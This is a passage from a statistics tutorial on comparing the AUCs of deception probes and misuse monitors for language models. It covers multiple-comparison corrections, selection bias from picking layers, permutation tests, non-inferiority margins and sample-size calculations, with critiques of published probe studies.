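The choice affects how much data a study needs. Hillis and Schartz use an example in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan of 114 patients. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897 (p = 0.0517). These are the numbers of patients that a similar study with five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05:

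| Conclusion covers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| These readers, new patients | 126 |
| New readers, these patients | 166 |
| New readers, new patients | 213 |

With eight readers, the last number would fall to 134. With three, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for drawing conclusions about new readers. With fewer than four, they recommend an analysis that treats the readers as fixed.

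### What corresponds to a radiologist?

A radiologist brings the same skill to both scanners and reads the same cases as her colleagues, and the study treats her as a random draw from a population of radiologists. The candidates in a probe study share these features to different degrees:

| Candidate | Affects both probe methods | Same test examples for each | Like a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
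| Seed | Not in a comparable way | Yes | Yes |
| Redrawn training set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions used in training | Yes | Yes | If drawn from a large pool |
| Test template | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Monitored language model | Yes | Only if all models read fixed texts | Rarely |

A redrawn training set works well as a reader. If both methods train on the same draw, an unusually informative set will help both, and the formula for paired readers applies. The instructions used to elicit honest and dishonest training responses can also serve as readers. They deserve attention because they had a large effect on the AUCs of Natarajan and colleagues' probes.

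Because each training run belongs to only one method, seeds fit a different design, in which each reader uses only one scanner. Cov₁ and the pairing of readers then disappear. With r runs per method, the standard error of the difference between the average AUCs becomes

SE² = s_A²/r + s_B²/r + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)

where s_A² and s_B² are the sample variances of the AUCs within each method.

Suppose five runs of method A have AUCs of 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and five runs of method B have AUCs of 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90. The average difference is 0.03, and both sample variances are 0.00025. Counting only the variation between runs gives a standard error of 0.010 and p = 0.02. If Cov₂ is 0.00030 and Cov₃ is 0.00022, the test examples add 0.00016 to the squared standard error, which raises the standard error to 0.016 and p to 0.07. More runs would reduce the standard error slightly,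 but it could not fall below 0.0126 without more test examples.

Test templates correspond to patients rather than readers, so the analyst can account for them by estimating the covariances with a cluster bootstrap.

The monitored language model is in some ways the closest match to a radiologist. If a model's activations represent deception clearly, any reasonable probe will do well on it, just as a skilled radiologist does well with either scanner. When each model writes its own responses, the test examples also differ between models. Hillis and Schartz describe a design for this case in which Cov₂ and Cov₃ are zero, but responses to shared prompts would probably still be somewhat correlated.

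But researchers usually choose models because they are popular and available, and several may come from one family. The Obuchowski-Rockette model assumes the same covariance between any two readers, which is doubtful if two of the models are versions of Llama and the third is a Qwen. Seven related models may provide little more evidence about new models than three unrelated ones. With so few models, it is safer to treat them as fixed, report the difference for each, and limit the conclusion to those models.

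### Holding out whole templates

Retraining doesn't show how a probe handles new templates if the same templates appear in both the training and the test data. In *leave-one-template-out* cross-validation, a researcher with 20 templates trains both probes on 19 of them, tests them on the remaining one, and repeats this for every template. If each template contains both classes, she gets 20 differences in AUC.

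These results show how well each method ranks examples within an unfamiliar template, and on which templates it fails. Comparing them with results from an ordinary random split also shows how much a probe benefits from having seen similar material in training. If the average AUC within templates is 0.95 when other versions of the same scenarios are in the training data and 0.80 when they aren't, 0.80 is the better estimate for new scenarios.

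The 20 differences are still dependent, because any two training sets share 18 of their 19 templates. The corrected t-test would use 1/20 + 1/19 in place of 1/20, which makes the standard error 43% larger, although the simulations described above didn't cover this use. If each template contains only one class, an AUC can't be computed within a template, and pooling would mix scores from different probes. In that case, it is better to put several templates of each class in every fold.

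It can be hard to decide what counts as a different template. Mishra and colleagues held out one family at a time, including all four versions of the problem, and their probe got an AUC of 0.760. In their audit, 71% of the held-out families belonged to a cluster of similar templates that was also in the training data. The 0.760 therefore mostly measures performance on new variations of familiar problems, and holding out whole clusters would have been a stricter test.

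Mishra and colleagues also held out whole areas of physics, such as thermodynamics, and got an AUC of 0.750. They concluded that generalization to new areas was not established, because shuffling the labels gave an average AUC of 0.734 (p = 0.368). This control is puzzling, since shuffling the labels that the probe learns to predict should give an average close to 0.5. Perhaps they shuffled the labels that assign families to areas instead. If so, holding out a real area lowered the AUC no more than holding out a random group of families, which would be encouraging. Even then, three areas would be too few to support a claim about new ones.

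Leave-one-template-out can only test templates like those already in the dataset. If one person wrote all 20 scenarios, a held-out scenario still has the same author, style and idea of what deception looks like as the other 19. A harder test is to freeze the probes and have someone else write new templates. Mishra and colleagues tested a frozen probe on only 15 new families and got an AUC of 0.820, which has a standard error of about 0.11 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

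To show that a *method* wins on new templates, a researcher has to vary the training and the templates together. She could use each method to train probes on several redrawn training sets, then score every probe on the same new templates. The formula for paired readers, with covariances from a cluster bootstrap, would then account for both sources of variation.

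## What happens when many layers, probes or datasets are compared?

A researcher who trains two kinds of probe on ten training sets at each of 30 layers gets 600 AUCs. If she picks the most impressive ones, she faces two problems that are easy to confuse.

If a researcher runs many significance tests, some will be significant by chance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the 0.05 level, where about three will be significant even if every null hypothesis is true. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95%.

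The probe with the highest measured AUC will look better than it is, even if the researcher runs no statistical tests. Suppose 20 probes all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 measured AUCs will be about 0.86 on average.

The two problems have different remedies. Correcting for multiple tests makes it harder to declare the best probe better than the others, but doesn't change its AUC of 0.86. Scoring the best probe on new examples brings the estimate back to about 0.80. If she tests only that probe on the new examples, she doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

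### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose a researcher compares five new probes with a baseline, using paired tests, and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. Without a correction, four of the five probes differ significantly from the baseline at the 0.05 level. But if no probe truly differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive, called the *family-wise error rate*, would be 23%.

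The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here five, so a p-value has to be at most 0.01 to be significant, and only 0.004 is. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.011 is below 0.0125, but 0.020 is above 0.0167, so two results are significant. Holm's procedure controls the same error rate as Bonferroni's and never yields fewer significant results. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) uses it for six pairwise tests and describes it as uniformly more powerful.

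The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. It gives the k-th smallest of m p-values a limit of 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest p-value within its limit, and counts that one and all smaller ones as findings. For the five p-values here, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value, 0.20, is above its limit of 0.05, but the fourth smallest, 0.030, is below its limit of 0.04, so there are four findings. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation.

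Many programs report *adjusted* p-values, which a reader can compare directly with 0.05:

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 0.030 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The choice of correction method can change whether a published result is significant at the 0.05 level. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, one of six tests had an uncorrected p-value of 0.011. The adjusted value was 0.033 with Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.055 with Holm.

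Benjamini-Hochberg removes few significant results when most of the tested effects are real. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected sets of 63 tests in which 84% to 91% of the results were significant before correction. Those percentages stayed the same with Benjamini-Hochberg but fell to between 65% and 84% with Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg's weaker guarantee matters more when real effects are rare. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted known effects in data for auditing language models. Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of the cases it flagged were real.

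Benjamini-Hochberg works well for screening, such as deciding which of 200 training prompts deserve a follow-up experiment. A claim that a particular probe beats the baseline needs Holm, because a 5% false discovery rate applies to the whole list of findings and doesn't guarantee any one of them.

### Which tests belong to one family?

A correction depends on the number of tests in the *family*, so a researcher can make a result significant by defining the family too narrowly. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* sensibly recommends grouping tests "by their claims, not by convenience". If a paper claims that at least one of five probes beats the baseline, all five tests belong in the same family, even if their results appear in separate tables, because any of them could have supported the claim. Unreported tests count too, so a researcher who tried 50 probes and reported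 five has a family of 50.

*Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) applies the Holm correction to a primary family of ten comparisons, which test the researchers' own model against ten others on one type of data. It leaves secondary comparisons out of this family and reports them with ordinary intervals. This keeps less important tests from making the correction on the main comparisons stricter, but it only works if the researchers choose the primary family before seeing the results and don't later present a secondary result as the main finding.

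Some claims need no correction for multiple comparisons. *Excess Separability* (2026) combined its measurements into a single number specified in advance, so it ran only one test, even though it used many layers. Bajwa and Poesio searched 32 layers by cross-validation using only training data, so the search can't make a chance result on the test data more likely. A claim that a probe beats the baseline on *every one* of five datasets needs no correction either. If the claim is false, at least one of the five null hypotheses is true, and the researcher wrongly makes the claim only if the test of that hypothesis also comes out significant.

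Corrections can't repair p-values that were wrong to begin with. If a test ignored shared templates, multiplying its p-value by five still ignores them.

### How much does picking the best inflate an AUC?

The inflation depends on the number of candidates, the standard error of each AUC, and the correlation between the AUCs. Probes from neighbouring layers read similar activations and score the same examples, so their AUCs tend to be too high or too low together. This leaves less room for one of them to stand out by luck. If all candidates have the same true AUC and a standard error of 0.03, the best one will exceed it by roughly these amounts on average:

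| Candidates | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.024 |

The table assumes that the AUC is measured on the same examples used to pick the best probe, and that the errors in the AUCs are normal. Going from 5 candidates to 100 only about doubles the inflation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) derives a bound that grows just as slowly, in proportion to √(log M) for M candidates. The paper studies how similar the activations of two neural networks are, which researchers often measure by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the highest similarity. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, so deeper models can look more alike merely because there are more pairs to choose from.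 Similarly, larger language models can seem to represent deception more clearly merely because they have more layers to choose from, if the evidence is the AUC at each model's best layer.

The inflation from selection is smaller when one candidate is truly much better than the rest, because it would score highest on almost any test set. The inflation is largest when the candidates are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

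### The best deception probe for each dataset

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues report results that involve two kinds of selection. They trained each probe on factual statements that a language model received once with an honest instruction and once with a dishonest one. They had Claude write 23 pairs of instructions based on a taxonomy of deception, 16 for kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment and 7 as controls. They tested the probes on ten datasets and compared them with a baseline probe trained with a generic pair of instructions.

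Choosing the taxonomy probe with the highest AUC on each of the ten datasets, and reporting those same AUCs, gives a mean of 0.797, compared with 0.689 for the baseline, a mean gain of 0.108. Choosing one probe for all ten datasets, using validation samples excluded from the evaluation, gives a gain of only 0.032.

In the methods section of their first preprint, from February 2026, Natarajan and colleagues disclose how they got the larger gain of 0.108: they "simply run all probes and report the best-performing one". But in the introduction and conclusion they present it as an improvement they achieved. The later version, published at ICML as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, calls the larger number a "post-hoc oracle" and gives the gain of 0.032 for comparison. This is a much better description, because nobody can choose a probe by its test AUC without already having the test labels. But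 the conclusion of the later version still says that the gain of 0.108 was "achieved".

Part of the 0.108 is probably real. On the sandbagging dataset, the best taxonomy probe had an AUC of 0.657 and the baseline had 0.518. With 74 honest and 127 deceptive examples, the AUC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.042. If 16 taxonomy probes were no better than the baseline and all the AUCs had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the best of the 16 would still beat the baseline by about 0.03 on average, which is far less than the observed gain of 0.139.

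The preprint also emphasizes that at least one taxonomy probe beat the baseline on every dataset, but this is weak evidence. If the baseline and the 16 probes were interchangeable, at least one probe would beat the baseline on any given dataset with probability 16/17. If the datasets were also independent, this would happen on all ten with probability (16/17)¹⁰, or about 55%.

One dataset, the part of MASK about known facts, accounts for 30% of the total gain, with the AUC rising from 0.374 to 0.697. Without it, the mean gain falls from 0.108 to 0.084. Reversing the sign of the baseline's scores on that dataset would have been enough to reduce its gain from 0.323 to 0.071. The preprint also reports a relative gain of 20.5%, although the mean gain of 0.108 is 15.7% of the baseline's mean AUC of 0.689. The 20.5% is apparently the average of the ten datasets' percentage gains, one of which was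 86%.

The smaller figure also has weaknesses. The validation samples came from only three of the ten datasets, and on one of those the baseline already had an AUC of 0.984, which left little room for a better probe to improve on it. Another of the three, AI Liar, has 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. If that count includes the 25 of each that the researchers set aside for validation, only two of each were left for testing, and an AUC computed from four honest-deceptive pairs is nearly meaningless.

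If a developer has no labelled examples of the deception she is worried about, 0.032 is the better guide. If she has some, she can choose a probe that suits them. The researchers could have estimated her gain by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and measuring its AUC on the other half. They ran a split-half check for the published version, but they report ranks instead of the gain in AUC on the held-out half. That gain is probably between 0.032 and 0.108.

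The researchers had 34 other pairs of instructions that varied the wording without targeting a kind of deception. Comparing the best of 16 of those on each dataset with the best of the 16 taxonomy probes would help show how much the taxonomy itself contributed, because both groups would have the same number of chances to score well. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that the taxonomy probes may do better for reasons unrelated to the kinds of deception they target.

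### Choosing a layer on the test data

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured the effect of choosing a layer by its test score. They trained a probe at every stage of six neural networks that process EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They used a trained and an untrained version of each network on three benchmarks, for 36 combinations in total. The highest test score was on average 0.034 above the test score of the stage that did best on validation data, and the largest gap was 0.191.

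Choosing the stage on test data rather than validation data also changed conclusions about where in the network the information is. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate stage seemed to beat the network's output when chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. For one model on a test for Alzheimer's disease, the difference went from +0.006 to −0.139.

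The average gap of 0.034 is best read as the amount by which published results could change if researchers stopped choosing layers on test data. It doesn't measure how far the highest test score exceeds its true value. The gap can't be negative, because it is the highest of a set of scores minus another score from the same set. Part of it may also be a real loss, because the Alzheimer's benchmark has only four test subjects, and the stage that works best on the validation subjects may truly be worse for those four. The average also mixes AUCs from two benchmarks with accuracies from a third.

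In other studies, the choice of layer hardly matters. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to detect hallucinations in three language models on three datasets with 4,135 to 20,000 examples. They checked for bias from selection with *nested* cross-validation, in which an inner round makes the choices and an outer round tests the result on data not used to make them. The bias was at most 0.010. Using the middle layer gave an average AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer.

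The bias was small in that study because the datasets were large, which gave the AUCs small standard errors, and because several neighbouring layers were almost equally good. Lee and colleagues took advantage of this by averaging the predictions from the five layers that did best in cross-validation, for an average AUC of 0.954. But even a bias of 0.010 would matter when judging that method, because it beats the best single layer by only 0.002.

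A plot of the AUC at every layer shows how much the choice of layer could matter. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), the curves are flat for three families of language models, so the AUC at the chosen layer is typical of the layers around it. For Qwen2.5, some probes had AUCs below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20, while the AUC reached 0.975 at the layer chosen on validation data, which was layer 22 in one version of the model.

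Two reasonable ways of choosing a layer can also lead to different conclusions. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to recognize unanswerable questions and tested them on datasets with other kinds of unanswerable questions. Before the first transfer test, they decided to conclude that a model represents the kinds differently if the mean AUC on the other datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the AUC on the original kind. Four of six models met this rule at the layer with the best average within-dataset AUC, but all six did when the layer was chosen separately for each training dataset. Correcting for multiple tests can't resolve such a disagreement, so it is best to report both results, as the paper does.

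### The maximum-statistic permutation test

A researcher who reports the best of 30 layers shouldn't compare its AUC with 0.5. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes on shuffled labels, which leaves nothing real to learn. The average AUC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer's AUC was as high as 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

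The maximum-statistic permutation test turns this comparison into a p-value:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real labels, including the search over layers, and record the best AUC.
2. Shuffle the labels in a way that respects the structure of the data. For contrast pairs, decide at random for each pair whether to swap its two labels. If a template has several examples of both classes, shuffle the labels within the template. If every template has only one class, shuffle the labels among whole templates.
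3. Use these shuffled labels at every layer. Retrain all the probes, repeat the search exactly as before, and record the best AUC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 1,000.
5. Compute p = (1 + K)/(B + 1), where K is the number of shuffles whose best AUC was at least as high as the real one.

The 95th percentile of the B best AUCs is a *chance ceiling*, the value that the best AUC from a search over noise exceeds 5% of the time.

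Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If the AUCs of neighbouring layers rise and fall together, searching 30 layers gives far fewer than 30 independent chances of finding a high AUC by luck. The permutation test accounts for this, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't, so it is stricter than necessary. Strong enough evidence still passes the stricter test. The weakest of the main AUCs reported by Kamiński and colleagues had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.001.

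The shuffling in step 2 has to respect clusters because free shuffling would also destroy real differences between clusters. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) trained probes to locate pockets in proteins and shuffled the labels only within each protein. Shuffling across proteins would have changed the size of each protein's pocket, making the task on shuffled labels easier than the real one for reasons unrelated to the probe. The study also computed a separate threshold for each layer, because probes can fit noise more easily at some layers than at others, and those layers would largely determine a single threshold shared by all.

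Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, applied the test to four versions of Bielik, a Polish language model. The probes had to distinguish questions about 42 famous athletes from questions about 42 invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the choice of layer each time. The chance ceilings for the probes were between 0.721 and 0.742. A single shuffle gave only 0.62 to 0.64, so one shuffled run is a poor substitute for the full test. (The ceilings are high partly because the study reports any AUC below 0.5 as 1 minus that AUC, and did the same for shuffled labels.)

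The real probes had AUCs between 0.990 and 1.000, far above the chance ceiling. Brzezinka also chose the layer on half of the athletes and measured the AUC on the other half, over 200 random splits. The AUCs fell by no more than 0.014. A high chance ceiling therefore doesn't mean that the reported AUC is badly inflated, because when the signal is strong, choosing the best layer can raise the AUC only slightly by chance.

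The ceiling matters more for weaker results from small samples. Brzezinka also trained probes to predict which famous athletes a model would hallucinate about. By one criterion, the largest model's sample had 5 hallucinated athletes and 37 correct ones. The probe's AUC was 0.805, but one shuffle of the labels, with a new search over layers, gave a higher AUC of 0.870.

The shuffled runs have to repeat *every* choice that depended on the labels. Brzezinka also tested measures of how concentrated the activations are, after capping extreme values at the 99th percentile. In a later check on the smallest model, this cap gave the highest AUC of the four settings tried. The shuffled runs repeated the choice of layer and measure but not the choice of cap. With AUCs around 0.95, this omission hardly affects the conclusion, but it could matter for a result just above the ceiling.

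*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used the version for contrast pairs on 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Each of 200 shuffles swapped the true and false labels at random within pairs and then repeated the search over layers. The best real AUC was 0.938, and the chance ceiling was 0.664. No shuffle reached the real value, so p = 1/201, or 0.005. On another dataset, with 250 pairs, an AUC of 0.638 gave the same p-value. That AUC is below the ceiling for the smaller dataset, so a chance ceiling from one study can't be applied to another.

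The ceiling also depends on how flexible the probe is. Vicidomini used the main direction of the differences within pairs, which stays the same regardless of which sentence is labeled true. Shuffling therefore gives this method less opportunity to fit noise than it gives an ordinary trained probe, so the ceiling is lower than Brzezinka's despite a similar number of examples.

Logistic regression probes have to be retrained for every shuffle of the labels, which can be slow when there are thousands of them. *Excess Separability* used ridge regression, whose cross-validated predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix can be computed once per layer and reused for every shuffle, so 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

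A significant result from a maximum-statistic test doesn't show that a probe detects what its name suggests. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on questions where a text contradicted what a language model had memorized. The probes were then tested on claims that a model had extracted from biographies in which Yen had altered a year. They were tested on detecting whether the model had restored the original year. The probe at the best of 21 layers had an AUC of 0.98, and the maximum-statistic test gave p = 0.0005, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

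But random directions in the activations at that layer had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims evidently differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction can separate them well. Shuffling the test labels only tests whether the scores are related to the labels. To test whether training had helped, Yen compared the probe at each layer with 2,000 random directions and applied Holm's correction across the 21 layers. Only the last layer remained significant, and only for two of the three ways of drawing random directions. In a related comparison, the p-value for layer 18 rose from 0.046 to 0.93.

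The test also doesn't show that the best layer or probe beats a baseline, because its null hypothesis is that no layer contains any information about the labels. The simplest way to test whether a probe beats the baseline is to choose the probe on one set of examples and compare the two on another with a paired test.

### Comparing probes across datasets

If two probes have been tested on several datasets, a researcher can ask whether one has a higher average AUC on these datasets or on datasets of this kind in general. To answer the first question, she can average the differences in AUC and combine their standard errors. If there are six independent datasets and each difference has a standard error of 0.012, the average difference has a standard error of 0.012/√6, or about 0.005. An average gain of 0.02 would then be clear evidence of a higher average AUC, but only on those six datasets.

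The Wilcoxon signed-rank test addresses the broader claim by treating each dataset as one observation. The analyst ranks the differences in AUC by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the datasets where probe A had the lower AUC. If neither probe has an advantage and the differences are symmetric around zero, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. With n datasets there are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns that give a rank sum at least as extreme as the observed one.

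These are the two-sided p-values when A wins on every dataset or on all but one:

| Datasets | A wins on all | A loses one, by the smallest margin | A loses one, by the largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

With five datasets, the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. Jeon and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained versions of the EEG model CBraMod after fine-tuning both on five benchmarks. The pretrained version did better on all five, by 0.010 to 0.237, but the p-value would be 0.063. They mention the same limitation for comparisons across five seeds.

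With six datasets, a Wilcoxon test can be significant only if the same probe wins on all of them. Suppose one probe's AUC is higher by 0.03 on average, and the measured differences are normally distributed across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.04. That probe has a 77% chance of winning on any one dataset, but only a 21% chance of winning on all six. With ten datasets, the chance of a significant result is still about one half. A nonsignificant Wilcoxon test on a handful of datasets is therefore very weak evidence that two probes are equally good.

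The test also treats the datasets as independent and gives them equal weight. Half of the ten datasets used by Natarajan and colleagues are parts of MASK, so the ten provide less evidence than ten unrelated datasets would. Because the weights are equal, AI Liar counts as much as a dataset with hundreds of examples. A random-effects model, like the one Chrabąszcz and colleagues used, can give more weight to the more precise differences.

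A Wilcoxon test on selected results is also misleading. Since the best taxonomy probe beat the baseline on all ten datasets, the test would give p = 0.002. But the test assumes that a useless method would lose half the time, whereas the best of 16 useless probes would almost always win.

A mean AUC can also hide important failures on particular datasets. Kamiński and colleagues tested each probe on datasets other than its training dataset, and the mean AUC for each of their six language models was between 0.72 and 0.83. But probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether mathematics was invented or discovered, had AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.57 on mathematics problems with missing information. The same probes had AUCs of about 0.995 on questions like those in their training data.

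Equal gains in AUC add the same amount to the mean across datasets, but they aren't equally important. Raising an AUC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of misranked pairs, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 reduces that number by only 2.5%. A table with the difference in AUC and its interval for each dataset shows where a probe gains and where it fails.

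## Does a difference in AUC settle which monitor to use?

A difference in AUC can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) tested monitors on 25,004 harmful and 91,585 harmless pieces of conversations. Suppose two monitors had AUCs near 0.95 on these data, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If the pieces were independent, a difference of 0.0012 would be significant at the 0.05 level, but few developers would switch monitors for that. The pieces come from only 6,282 conversations, so the difference needed for significance is actually larger. With a small test set, a difference large enough to matter can easily fail to reach significance.

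### Deciding what difference would matter

In *Ready to ROC?*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025) advise researchers to choose a *smallest effect size of interest* before they collect data. For two monitors, this is the smallest difference in AUC that would change someone's decision. They advise against general benchmarks, such as calling every AUC above 0.9 excellent, because the required AUC depends on costs. In their example from eyewitness research, an interview technique that requires expensive training might need an AUC of 0.80 to be worthwhile, while 0.60 might be enough for a simple instruction that costs nothing.

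*Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) derives minimum requirements for sensitivity and specificity from the consequences of errors. One example is a rule for deciding which children with a sore throat should get antibiotics. About 35 in 100 have a bacterial infection, but doctors were prescribing antibiotics to at least 60. The researchers evaluating such rules wanted at most 40 prescriptions per 100 children and a sensitivity of at least 85%. Treating 85% of the infected children takes 30 prescriptions, which leaves 10 for the 65 uninfected ones, so the specificity also has to be about 85%. One rule met both requirements, but its confidence intervals extended below them, so the researchers did not consider it accurate enough.

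The same reasoning applies to monitors. If a developer handles a million harmless conversations a day and her reviewers can read 10,000, her monitor's false positive rate can be at most 1%. She then has to decide how much lower a detection rate she would accept at that false positive rate in exchange for a cheaper monitor.

That decision is hard to express as a difference in AUC. Suppose the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the current monitor has an AUC of 0.966. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detects 60% of harmful conversations, while a monitor with an AUC 0.02 lower would detect 48%. In this case, a margin of 0.02 would allow detections to fall by a fifth, even though it sounds strict.

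### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two monitors are equally good, although researchers often assume it does. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. Of these, 67% claimed equivalence after a nonsignificant test for a difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

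Suppose a researcher has decided that differences in AUC below 0.02 don't matter. These are the claims she could make about monitors A and B, and what the confidence interval for the difference (A's AUC minus B's) has to look like:

| Claim | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A is better | 95% interval above 0 |
| A is better by an amount that matters | 95% interval above 0.02 |
| A is at most slightly worse (*non-inferiority*) | 95% interval above −0.02 |
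| A and B are about equally good (*equivalence*) | 90% interval between −0.02 and 0.02 |

An equivalence test uses a 90% confidence interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, each of which leaves 5% in one tail. One tests whether the difference in AUC is above −0.02, and the other tests whether it is below 0.02. Both have to be significant, so they need no correction for multiple comparisons.

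Now suppose A is a probe that takes little compute, B is a language-model monitor, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.030 to 0.025. The estimated difference is −0.0025 and the standard error is 0.0275/1.645, or 0.0167, so the 95% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.030. It includes 0, so neither monitor is significantly better. But the 90% interval extends past the margin on both sides, so the researcher can't show that the monitors are equivalent either. Nor can she claim that the probe is non-inferior, because its AUC might be 0.035 lower. Her study was too small, and if the true AUCs are equal, she would need about six times as many examples for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

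For a probe that takes little compute, non-inferiority is usually the more useful claim, because a probe that turns out to be better is also acceptable. In Hillis and Schartz's test, the null hypothesis is that the new method's AUC is lower than the standard method's by at least the margin. McKenzie and colleagues call their probes comparable to medium-sized language models without stating a margin, and Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes in similar terms despite wide error bars. A paper could make such a claim testable by specifying the language model and the margin, then reporting a paired interval for the difference in AUC.

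If the probe passes a non-inferiority test, the researcher can then test whether it is better, without correcting for multiple tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes an analysis planned this way, with a margin of 5 percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

Medical studies have used very different non-inferiority margins for AUC. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which tested whether AI could remove normal scans before radiologists saw them, used 0.05. *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* used 0.01. With a margin of 0.05, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 could be replaced by one that misranks twice as many pairs.

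Whether two AUCs count as equivalent can depend on the choice of equivalence margin. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance* compared computed radiography, film and digitized film mammograms, and found AUC differences of at most 0.034. With a margin of 0.1, three pairs of devices were equivalent. The differences for two other pairs were so uncertain that showing equivalence would have required margins of 0.118 and 0.133. With a margin of 0.05, few comparisons of AUC, accuracy or sensitivity showed equivalence. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can therefore largely choose the conclusion.

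### How many examples does a comparison need?

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For a paired comparison with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the number needed in each class for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_A + V_B − 2r√(V_A × V_B)) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in AUC and r is the correlation between the two AUCs. V_A and V_B are the variances of the AUCs multiplied by n. By Hanley and McNeil's approximation, V = θ/(2 − θ) + 2θ²/(1 + θ) − 2θ² for an AUC of θ.

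For AUCs of 0.93 and 0.95, V is 0.0356 and 0.0254. With r = 0.8, the expression in the second pair of brackets is 0.0129, and n is 7.85 × 0.0129/0.0004, or about 254. The last column of this table assumes 25 examples per template and a correlation of 0.1 within templates, which gives a design effect of 3.4:

| Correlation between the AUCs | Examples per class, independent | Examples per class, 25 per template |
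|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,198 | 4,074 |
| 0.5 | 608 | 2,068 |
| 0.8 | 254 | 864 |
| 0.9 | 135 | 459 |

The relevant correlation within templates is between *differences* in placement values. A small pilot study can estimate both this correlation and r. With r = 0.8 and one class per template, the researcher needs about 35 templates for each class.

Non-inferiority tests can need far more data than this. If both monitors have a true AUC of 0.95 and r is 0.8, 200 independent examples per class give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a margin of 0.02. If the probe's true AUC is instead 0.94, the study needs about 890 per class for the same chance, because the true difference of 0.01 is half the margin.

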